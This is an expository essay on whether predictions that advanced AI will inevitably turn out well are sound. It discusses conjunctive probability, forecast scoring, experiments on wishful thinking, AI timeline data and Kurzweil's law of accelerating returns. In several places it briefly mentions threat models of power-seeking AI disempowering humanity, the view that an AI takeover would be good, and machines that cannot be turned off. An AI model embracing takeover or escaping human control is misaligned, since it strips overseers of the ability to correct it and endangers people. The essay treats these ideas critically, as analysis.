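# Predictions that advanced AI will inevitably turn out well, and when they become wishful thinking

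## What a claim of inevitable good outcomes has to prove

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) range from human extinction to lasting abundance. Some hopeful forecasters claim that AI will bring good outcomes whatever people now choose to do about it. Engineers, investors, company heads and philosophers have put forward versions of this view. Some appeal to the past record of technology, others to economic competition or the nature of intelligence. Such an inevitability claim is much harder to establish than ordinary optimism about AI.

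### Terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky gave the term roughly that sense in 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They shifted much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* points out that some writers use the term more loosely, for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine.

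The definition doesn't imply that the change is for the better. It also concerns AI's effects, whereas superintelligence means AI whose ability far exceeds that of humans in nearly every intellectual task. A system might transform the economy without being superintelligent, and a superintelligence might have no effect if nobody used it.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, its users or humanity intend. Those parties can want different things, so a system that does exactly what its developer intends may still harm everyone else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines alignment broadly in its glossary, as systems reliably pursuing human values and interests. A prediction that researchers will solve alignment can therefore mean different things, depending on whose intentions the forecaster has in mind.

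*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. For a yes-or-no question, this is a single number, such as a 70% chance of rain. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Someone who says "If researchers solve alignment, AI will cure most diseases" has made no prediction about a future in which researchers fail. Other people can easily drop the condition when they repeat the forecast.

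### Possible, likely, inevitable

People often conflate three claims about AI: that a good outcome is possible, that it is likely, and that it will happen whatever we do. To show that it is possible, a forecaster only has to describe one coherent path to it. To show that it is likely, they have to weigh that path against the others. To show that it is inevitable, they have to show that every course of action now open to people leads to it.

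A high probability of a good outcome does not make it inevitable, because the outcome may still depend on what people choose. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that governments and companies will take serious precautions, and expects a good outcome 99% of the time if they do and 50% of the time if they don't. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. Much of that optimism is confidence that people will act sensibly. If they heard the forecast, decided precautions were unnecessary and dropped them, the chance of a good outcome would fall to 50%.

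A critic can therefore refute an inevitability claim by identifying one course of action that is open to people now and has a real chance of ending badly, even if people are unlikely to take it.

In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the social scientist boyd (2024) describes determinism as the belief that if we do x, then y must follow, and finds it among both enthusiasts and critics of AI. The paper proposes instead treating a technology as something that makes some futures easier to reach and others harder. Chemotherapy, for example, shifts a patient's odds by an amount that depends on the cancer and the patient, and no responsible doctor promises the result. Anyone who claims that AI will inevitably turn out well has to explain why AI is different. One attempted explanation is technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a fixed path and shapes society more than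 society shapes it.

The word "now" matters too, because an outcome can be open at one date and settled at a later one. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual effect of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to appear. So it isn't absurd to say that some large change from AI is already inevitable. But his suggestion concerns the size of the change, and society could be transformed in ways that people aren't glad of.

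### The four premises

Anyone who says that AI will inevitably turn out well is committed to at least four premises:

1. Arrival: transformative AI gets built.
2. Control: it stays controllable, or else it is benign without control.
3. Distribution: its gains reach most people.
4. Value: the resulting world deserves to be called good.

The premises about arrival, control and distribution are empirical. Evidence bears on them, and events will eventually show whether they were true. The value premise is normative. It concerns how we ought to judge the result, so two people could agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about it. Suppose machines do all paid work and everyone lives comfortably on a public income. Two observers with the same income data could still disagree about whether people had been liberated or had lost their purpose and bargaining power.

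The same split appears in arguments for the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. Five concern what developers and AI systems will do. The sixth is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that someone could deny this, for example because they believe highly intelligent systems converge on worthwhile goals. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons not to worry about superintelligence, includes the view that an AI takeover would be a good thing. Someone with this view can be optimistic about AI while expecting an outcome most people would call a disaster.

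Avoiding catastrophe is also easier than achieving a good outcome. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) classifies the ways humanity might survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, it might become extremely powerful but have goals that keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. In the first case, humanity survives this particular danger but doesn't get the promised benefits of a transformation. A forecaster who argues only that the doomsayers are wrong must therefore still address whether the outcome would be valuable and how its benefits would be distributed.

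To support a claim of inevitability, each empirical premise must also hold whatever people choose, and the control premise has difficulty meeting that requirement. If AI stays safe because engineers test it and governments regulate it, its safety depends on their doing so. Carlsmith expects serious failures to trigger product recalls, new laws and international agreements, which might well be enough to avert catastrophe. This is a reason for hope, but these responses also depend on human choices. A defender of inevitability would have to argue that AI is benign by nature, or that the incentives to correct it are so strong that somebody always will. Carlsmith doubts that incentives are that reliable, since less cautious developers may press ahead and put pressure on others to follow.

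People's choices can also affect whether advanced AI arrives. Carlsmith observes that nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that societies have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. These cases show that people don't always use a technology just because it is feasible and useful, though they don't show that people will hold back AI, where the commercial rewards are larger.

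### What happens when the premises are joined

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of each of the four premises. If the premises are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. That leaves roughly a one in three chance that at least one fails. To be 99% sure that all four hold, the forecaster would need to be about 99.75% sure of each.

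Daniel Kahneman reports that people tend to overestimate the probability that several events will all happen, in a 1974 passage quoted on Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making. He attributes this to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little. Someone who finds each premise very plausible may find the conclusion very plausible too, without having multiplied the probabilities.

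A serious objection to this multiplication, however, is that almost any conclusion comes out improbable if an argument is split into enough steps and each is given a modest-looking probability. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith, whose six probabilities multiplied to about 5%, lists three ways it can happen. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, so they treat the premises as less connected than they are. They are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final probability. The conclusion might also be true even if a premise is false. For that last reason, he thought his 5% should go up by a point or two. In 2022 he revised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

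Correlation between the premises can help the optimist's case, but it can't make a good outcome certain. The exact rule is to multiply the probability of arrival by the probability of control given arrival, then by the probability of distribution given both, and so on. A world competent enough to keep AI under control might well be competent enough to spread the gains, so the later probabilities could be higher than the earlier ones. If they are 90%, 95%, 97% and 98%, the product is about 81%. When four premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the probability that all of them hold can be anywhere from 60%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. Independence gives 66%, which is near the bottom of that range, so the critics have a point. But the probability that all the premises hold can never exceed the probability of the least likely one, so correlation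 can turn a moderate forecast into a confident one without making it a certainty.

Other routes to a good outcome also raise its probability. If the future had a 30% chance of going well even where one of the premises failed, the total in the independent case would rise from 66% to about 76%. Some of that increase would come from good futures without transformative AI, which don't support the claim that AI will bring about a good outcome.

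The same arithmetic applies to pessimists. In Cappelen and colleagues' approach, humanity is doomed only if every survival story fails, so the chances of failure are multiplied. If each of four stories has a 90% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 66%. Leaving out survival stories would make that figure too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite trick, in which an argument adds up alternative routes to an event. Seven independent routes at 10% each give a 52% chance that at least one occurs, and adding more routes raises that chance.

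This suggests treating the 66% as a consistency check rather than an estimate of how AI will go. The figure depends on how many premises someone chooses to list, and splitting distribution into two premises at 90% each would lower it to 59%. The check is useful for catching one specific mistake, stating the conclusion as certain after admitting some doubt about every premise.

### What certainty costs

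Forecasters who state probabilities can score their accuracy, and the scores show how heavily a near-certain forecast is penalized if it turns out wrong. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the best-known method. The Brier score is now usually written as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so its scores are twice as large.) Another method, the logarithmic score, takes the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

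| Stated chance of a good outcome | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it fails | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 1.08 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Moving from 80% to 99% improves the Brier score by about 0.04 if the outcome is good and worsens it by 0.34 if it isn't. One failure cancels the gain from more than eight successes, so 99% has the better expected score only when the true probability is above 89.5%. For someone whose premises support 66%, saying 99% gives an expected penalty of about 0.34, against 0.23 for saying 66%. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. Under the logarithmic score, which Waghmare and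 Ziegel say the forecasting site Metaculus uses, later successes can never offset the penalty for a literal claim of inevitability that fails.

Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". He also reported that some early users criticized the score, partly, he thought, because they were disillusioned by how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence. In one series of 85 forecasts, it rained on only about half of the occasions when they had put the probability of rain at 80% or more. Those forecasts were poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities did not match how often the forecast events happened.

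Weather forecasters can test their predictions every day, but a forecast about the arrival of transformative AI may get only one test. A single good outcome would not show that a forecast of 99% was right, since a forecaster who gave 66% would have expected it too. It is also unclear who would decide whether the outcome was good, because the value premise has no standard measure like the one for rainfall. Without criteria fixed beforehand, an optimist could count nearly any surviving society as a success.

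### Optimism, wishful thinking and promotion

Reasoned optimism means assigning a high, even very high, probability to a good outcome because the evidence supports it, and being open to revising that probability if the evidence changes. Wishful thinking means believing something more firmly than the evidence allows because one wants it to be true. Someone who wants an outcome can still judge its chances correctly, and overconfidence can have other causes, such as forgetting to multiply the probabilities of the steps an outcome requires. Researchers try to isolate the effect of the wish in experiments on desirability bias, the measured tendency to give an outcome a higher probability because it is wanted. That effect is much harder to identify in a single essay or speech.

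Promotion is different again, because people can promote a claim whether or not they believe it. A founder seeking money may tell investors that a product will certainly change the world while privately putting the chance at one in five. boyd notes that venture capitalists and the National Science Foundation both want to hear deterministic pitches. Promotion of this sort isn't always harmful. boyd cites research by Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi on NASA space missions, where teams project their present work into a definite future. The shared plan helps them cooperate and shields them somewhat from uncertainty about resources. But a plan that helps a team by leaving out doubt gives outsiders a poor estimate of the odds.

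A forecast that AI will inevitably turn out well is not false just because the speaker sells AI. Philosophers call this mistake, judging a claim by where it came from, the genetic fallacy. The same kind of suspicion falls on people who warn of disaster. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* records the suspicions that companies want hype or favourable regulation, that safety researchers want funding, and that some people have a psychological need for an apocalypse. If an interested motive made a forecast false, then "AI will inevitably turn out well" and "AI will not inevitably turn out well" would both be false as soon as each had an interested supporter, which is impossible because one of them has to be true.

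Motive matters when we have to take somebody's word. If a company head reports unpublished results that make the control premise look sound, a financial stake in the answer is a good reason to want independent confirmation. Motive matters much less when the argument is public, because anyone can examine the premises without trusting the person making it.

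## How wishes change forecasts in experiments

Many people who predict a good future with AI also want it, but that alone doesn't show that the wish produced the prediction. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a review of research on desirability bias, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out that such figures have several possible explanations. Some voters may have expected a candidate to win because they wanted him to. Others may have come to favour the man they expected to win, or may have known something about a candidate that made them both like him and rate his chances highly.

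To isolate the effect of a wish, experimenters have to control which outcome people want, usually by attaching a prize to it, and then see whether forecasts shift. Krizan and Windschitl looked for studies that did this and gave participants no control over the result. The second condition matters because a runner who badly wants to win, for example, may train harder and so be right to expect a better result. They found only 17 reports and called the evidence that desires influence expectations "surprisingly thin".

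### Guessing a card and judging its odds

The clearest effect comes from a card game that Marks tried on children in 1951. She told the children what share of each pack were picture cards and asked whether they expected to draw one. Drawing a picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. The effect was much weaker among undergraduates who played the game in 1953. Across all packs, 61% expected a marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

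Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 adult samples totaling 841 people and found an odds ratio of 2.26. This means that if half of a group predict a card when it loses them money, about 69% would predict it when it wins them money.

When experimenters asked for a probability instead of a prediction, the bias disappeared. Across nine samples and 286 people, the average effect was 0.01 standard deviations. A likely reason is that someone who knows that half the cards are marked also knows that the chance of drawing a marked one is 50%. If asked to predict whether the next card will be marked, the same person has no reason to prefer either answer and may choose the one they want to be true. Consistent with this, the effect on predictions tended to be largest for evenly split packs, although the differences between packs weren't statistically significant. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in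 *The desirability bias in predictions*, tested this explanation, which they call biased guessing, in five experiments, and the results supported it.

On this account, the card players predicted what they hoped for without misjudging its odds. Someone who says that AI will end poverty may be doing the same, picking the most attractive of several futures they consider possible. Asking them for a probability would help show whether they have also misjudged the odds.

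Experiments on more realistic events gave mixed results. Of the seven that Krizan and Windschitl found, four showed a significant bias. The average effect in the five they could pool was 0.20 standard deviations, which is small by convention. In one pair of experiments, the researcher split people arbitrarily into two darts teams, and people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents rated them. In a trivia contest that Krizan and Windschitl ran, participants didn't favour their own side overall. They were too optimistic about their teammate on easy subjects, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music.

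Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, ran seven experiments and found almost no wishful thinking. Their participants judged the chance of drawing a coloured bead from a jar, of one parent winning a custody fight, and of the Dow Jones index moving more than 20 points in a week. There was slight evidence of bias only when participants stood to win a prize if a particular contestant in a story won. Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that a wish can affect which evidence comes to mind, but not the probability people draw from a given body of evidence.

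### Stronger wishes

These experiments may have found so little because the participants didn't care very much about the outcomes. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) make this objection in *Hope Over Experience*, noting that a $5 prize may not produce the kind of desire that people bring to a marriage or a medical diagnosis. They instead studied fans of American football, who already cared a great deal, and asked them to predict the winner and margin of each game before every week of the 17-week 2008 season. The analysis covers the 386 fans, out of 728 who took part, who completed at least 14 weeks. Each fan could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, and the best forecaster each week won a further $50.

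In every week of the season, fans predicted a win for their favourite team at least 60% of the time, but those teams won half their games. Fans were about 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, or 16 points after the researchers controlled for the bookmakers' point spread, team quality, the fan's familiarity with the team, and other factors. Half the sample also rated each week how much they wanted a particular win, and their bias was greater for the wins they wanted more.

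Fans overrated their team as much after four months of results as after four weeks, even though they got better at predicting which games it would win.

The bias was largest in close games. When the point spread implied a 50% chance of victory, fans picked their own team about 70% of the time. Massey and colleagues describe this as turning an even chance into a 70% probability, which slightly overstates the result because the fans chose winners and never stated a probability. As with the cards, a fan who thought a game was a toss-up could have picked their team because they hoped it would win. But such tie-breaking can't fully explain the bias, because fans also predicted bigger margins in their team's favour.

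The researchers also couldn't assign people a favourite team at random, so they had to rule out other explanations statistically. And fans may have backed their team out of loyalty without believing the prediction. Massey and colleagues think loyalty is an unlikely explanation, because the bias extended to teams people merely liked and faded when a game looked one-sided. They admit that larger payments wouldn't settle the question, since loyalty might sustain the bias and hedging against disappointment might shrink it. Still, this study provides much better evidence than the card games do that strong wishes can distort real predictions.

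### Fear, payment and clearer evidence

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested people who had something to dread, whereas most earlier laboratory studies had offered something to hope for. Across five experiments, 1,714 participants saw a pattern on a screen and had to say which of two types it was. In the first experiment, one type meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds of the answer. In the others, the threat was a loss of money. The answer did not affect whether the shock or loss came, and a correct answer could earn a bonus, so participants had good reason to report what they saw.

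Participants were less accurate when the pattern was the type linked to a shock. The experimenters varied which type was linked to the shock, so the result can't be due to one type being harder to recognise. Participants were judging a pattern already on the screen, but the judgement works like a forecast, because a participant who decides that the pattern is the safe type has also decided that no shock is coming.

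Harder patterns produced more wishful thinking, and larger payments mostly made no difference. In the first three experiments, raising the bonus by a factor of up to 200 made people take longer and report concentrating more, but it didn't make them more accurate or less biased. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that extra effort couldn't improve accuracy on those tasks, so they designed a fourth experiment in which participants had unlimited time and could find the right answer by counting. The larger bonus did reduce bias in that experiment, but only among those who worked harder for it. About 40% of participants counted more often when the bonus was larger, according to a 2022 working paper by Engelmann and colleagues.

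This helps make sense of earlier results on payment. In the card experiments, the odds ratio was 2.09 where researchers had encouraged accuracy, with money or instructions, and 2.31 where they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues also cite work by Simmons and Massey in which football fans remained overoptimistic when offered up to $50 for accuracy. Money seems to help when it leads people to get better evidence, and fans can't learn the score of a future game by thinking harder. An investor with a fortune invested in AI has a strong incentive to be right about it, but that incentive may do little to correct a bias on questions that more research wouldn't clarify.

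In the fifth experiment, with 600 people, participants showed wishful thinking when the experimenters presented the money as a possible loss. When they presented it as a possible gain, participants were if anything too pessimistic. Waiting eight seconds for a shock is very different from forecasting the next fifty years of AI, so the result may not carry over. If it does, fear of a catastrophe would distort people's forecasts more than the prospect of abundance would, and the belief that the danger is small would need the most scrutiny. The evidence that fear causes the bias is incomplete. People who reported more anxiety showed more bias, but raising the size of the loss increased reported anxiety without significantly increasing bias.

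### Judging the evidence itself

The proportion of red beads in a jar determines the odds of drawing one. Evidence about the effects of a social policy or a new technology is rarely so clear, and people have to decide which of it to trust.

In *Wishful Thinking*, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied how people judged evidence about day care. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Parents and Science*, the volunteers considered themselves "very likely" to have children, and they read about two invented studies comparing day care with care at home. The studies used different designs and reached opposite conclusions. Bastardi and colleagues concluded that the volunteers' evaluations of this evidence depended more on what they wanted to be true than on what they had believed at the start.

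This seems to conflict with Bar-Hillel and Budescu's view that wishes don't affect how people judge the evidence in front of them. The difference may lie in the kind of evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose work Krizan and Windschitl draw on, argued that people reach the conclusion they want only to the extent that they can reasonably justify it. That is harder with beads, because there is one correct way to get from the proportions to a probability. When two studies with different designs conflict, a reader can find a respectable reason to prefer either.

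Arguments about AI contain plenty of such material. A forecaster can find past cases in which machines raised wages and cases in which they didn't, and can plausibly argue that either set is the better guide. So the day-care result is probably more relevant to AI than the card-game results are, though it comes from a single study of a personal decision.

Researchers also disagree about whether people learn more from good news than from bad. Sharot, Korn and Dolan reported in 2011 that people give too little weight to bad news about their own futures. Engelmann and colleagues note that this research didn't experimentally vary what people wanted, and that critics, among them Shah and colleagues in 2016, think ordinary Bayesian updating could explain it. (Bayesian updating means changing a belief by as much as the evidence warrants, given what one already knew.)

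An unbiased person could seem to ignore bad news. Suppose a runner who has never smoked puts her risk of heart disease at 10% and then learns that the average is 30%. She has good reason to think that the average doesn't apply to her, so she might raise her estimate only to 12%. Suppose she has also guessed, knowing nothing about burglary rates, that her risk of burglary is 40%, and then learns that the average is 25%. She should lower that estimate most of the way to 25%. It would be reasonable for her to move much further on the good news than on the bad. To show a bias, researchers would have to know how far she should have moved in each case. Evidence from other kinds of belief doesn't settle the matter either. According to Engelmann and colleagues, one study of the chances of winning money found no asymmetry, and studies of news that bears on people's self-image have given mixed results.

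### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people may let their wishes influence their forecasts less when they know they will soon learn whether they were right. This effect is weak at best, since football fans stayed biased even though they got results every week, but forecasters of transformative AI may go decades without any results.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, apply research on expert judgement to this problem. Experts tend to do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks without it, and predicting human-level AI is close to the worst case. When experts disagree, Armstrong and Sotala favour those who stay close to empirical knowledge and are less rigid about theory, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 work. A forecaster who answers every question from one big idea, such as that technology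 always advances exponentially, does badly by that standard. Such rigidity needn't come from a wish, and a pessimist with one big idea has the same weakness. But it can protect a wish, because someone who draws the same conclusion from a theory whatever happens never has to give up a hope that rests on it.

The most direct test for wishful thinking in AI forecasts concerns the dates they predict. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive in the last years of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. He called this the Maes-Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers. The dates reportedly matched the years in which the predictors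 would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on predictions of human-level AI. Their database held 95 dated predictions, and they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of these, or 22%, placed AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. An earlier analysis of the same database, *AI timeline predictions*, had used 37 predictions and found six, or 16%. Both figures are close to the 20% expected by chance in a ten-year window if predictions were spread evenly over fifty years.

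AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, checked a version of the same data in another way. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old might say it was 50 years away and a 70-year-old might say 15. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time would then be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

So there is little sign that these forecasters chose dates early enough for AI to save their own lives. But AI Impacts points out that human-level AI wouldn't obviously save anyone from death, whereas uploading might, so the law could still hold for predictions about uploading. Wishes could also affect predicted dates in ways unrelated to age. Armstrong and Sotala found that just over a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work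 seem important, but far enough away that a failed prediction won't embarrass them during their career. That motive would also be self-serving, though the clustering alone doesn't show that the predictors had it.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, which suggested that expertise was useless for the purpose. This comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison.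 Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them. (AGI in the table stands for artificial general intelligence, a modern name for AI with broadly human-level abilities.)

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
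| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warns that the data are sparse, but the groups no longer look alike. People trying to build AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers did. They may have wanted AGI sooner, but they may equally have known more about it, or have chosen the field because they already thought it was near. The figures for Roosevelt's supporters have the same ambiguity. The mistake doesn't affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which used only ages and dates.

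A more basic limitation of that test is that it concerns when AI will arrive, and a person can expect AI soon while dreading it. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. A correlation would be more relevant, though it wouldn't show that hope caused the earlier forecasts.

### Signs of wishful thinking

The list below of signs of wishful thinking omits wanting AI to go well. It also omits predicting human-level AI within one's own lifetime, because the data don't support the Maes-Garreau law for that kind of AI. The listed signs have better support, but carelessness alone can produce most of them, and they can also appear in forecasts of disaster.

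- The forecaster names an outcome but won't give a probability. In the card games, the bias showed up in people's guesses and vanished when they had to state the odds.
- Confidence stays high where the evidence is ambiguous. Football fans were most biased about close games, and Engelmann's participants about the patterns that were hardest to tell apart.
- The forecaster holds unwelcome studies to a stricter standard than welcome ones. One can ask whether they would still accept a method if it had given the opposite result.
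- All the examples point the same way. If wishes affect which evidence comes to mind, as Bar-Hillel and Budescu think, the forecaster may be reasoning soundly from a one-sided collection. The thing to look for is what they have left out.
- Failed predictions don't reduce the forecaster's confidence. Massey and colleagues cite Tetlock's research on people who persuade themselves that a wrong prediction was almost right.
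- One theory supplies every answer, and the forecaster can't say what evidence would count against it.
- The conclusion removes a fear. This is the weakest sign, because some fears are groundless and somebody has to be able to say so, but it is a good reason to check the argument for the others.

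## Ray Kurzweil: from faster computers to a good future

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built a reading machine for the blind and commercial speech-recognition systems, has argued since 1990 that computers are on course to overtake human intelligence. He expects AI to do everything a human can do by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold, an event he calls the Singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text published by the University of Southern California, Kurzweil treats the Singularity as "not just likely but inevitable" because it follows from a "law of accelerating returns".

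### The law of accelerating returns

The law starts from exponential growth. If a quantity is now Q₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)

Doubling every year for twenty years multiplies a quantity by 2²⁰, or about a million. Doubling every two years over the same period multiplies it by about 1,000, and doubling every three years by about 100.

Kurzweil's main example is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 will buy. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted this for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it had grown exponentially. He attributes the growth to feedback, since engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. In his model, computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to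 computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so it doubles at regular intervals.

No single technology can keep this up, because each follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. But he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to continue the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each had taken over when the one before it reached its limits. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

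Kurzweil also found that the growth rate itself was growing. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. His explanation is that people spend more on computing as it improves, which speeds up the feedback. He fitted this curve to the data:

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here C is calculations per second per $1,000 and y is the year. The exponent grows exponentially too, so Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The curve implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2050. Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and calculated that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049.

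Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested the law by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. It held up well for computing, because they could think of few plausible ways for technological civilization to have survived the past fifty years without exponential growth in computing.

Armstrong and colleagues criticized the general version of the law, which covers all technology and the biological evolution that preceded it, much more strongly. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have brought down the European nations before the Renaissance. If any of these events was possible, then no law fixed the timing of progress. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist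 or cosmologist who endorsed the general law, and they suggest treating it as a "literary device".

The general law is also hard to test because progress, unlike calculations per second, has no unit of measurement. Kurzweil predicts, for example, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Even in computing, four successful transitions from one technology to another don't guarantee that the next replacement will be ready in time. It was even more doubtful that the growth rate itself would keep rising, because many chip engineers already thought the recent acceleration was temporary when Kurzweil was writing.

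### From the curve to a good future

Kurzweil calls fast hardware necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. In 2001 he expected the software to come from scanning the human brain and copying its design. He also expected machines to surpass human intelligence soon after matching it, because computers can copy what they learn to one another and their circuits run millions of times faster than neurons.

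In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with their machines and so escape the limits of their bodies and brains. He says this will let us live as long as we want and "gain power over our fates". He also expects technology to match and then far exceed the best human traits, including emotional and moral intelligence.

The merger is also his main reason for not fearing the machines. A separate superintelligence might turn against us, but Kurzweil thinks that AI derived from human minds will carry on human civilization. He wrote in 2001 that superhuman intelligences would probably seem like "transcendent servants" to people who choose to stay biological, meeting those people's needs with a trivial part of their power. Yet in the same essay he warns that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that we won't really be able to turn the machines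 off. If so, we need a very good reason to trust whatever is in control instead. Its human origin is a weak reason, since humans have often treated those with less power badly.

Kurzweil acknowledges the dangers. He describes the Singularity as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and devotes a chapter of his 2005 book to the risks of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including "unfriendly" AI. He opposes the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that researchers give up the most dangerous technologies, and puts much of his hope in defensive technologies.

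His confidence that such defences will work has a more personal source in the Tom Swift Jr. novels he loved as a boy, in which a young inventor repeatedly saves himself, and often the human race, with an ingenious idea. Kurzweil writes that he still believes their moral, which is that whatever problem we face, some idea will let us prevail, and that we can find it and then need to implement it.

This is a statement of faith, and it leaves out timing. A defence against an engineered virus is of little use if it arrives after the virus has spread. Somebody also has to put the idea into practice. So even if the Singularity is inevitable, on Kurzweil's own account a good Singularity depends on what people choose.

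His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the dates of 2029 and 2045. It has a chapter on peril and another arguing that life is getting exponentially better. The latter makes a different kind of argument because it draws on trends in how people live as well as in what computers can do.

### What more computing doesn't guarantee

The computing curve supports only one of the four premises that an inevitability claim needs, which is that advanced AI will arrive. It shows how many calculations someone can buy for $1,000, but not what they want to calculate, whether the machine will do as they intend, or who else will benefit. A hospital looking for a cure and a terrorist designing a disease can both use a millionfold increase in computing power. Arguments from the falling price of AI, such as Sam Altman's, have the same gap.

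Kurzweil's disagreement with Joy illustrates the gap between faster computers and a good future. At a conference in 2003, Kurzweil thought he and Joy were almost the only speakers to take exponential growth into account. When others dismissed Joy's fears as technically far-fetched, Kurzweil defended him. The two men accepted much the same growth curve, yet one became known as an optimist and the other as a pessimist, so their disagreement is about something else.

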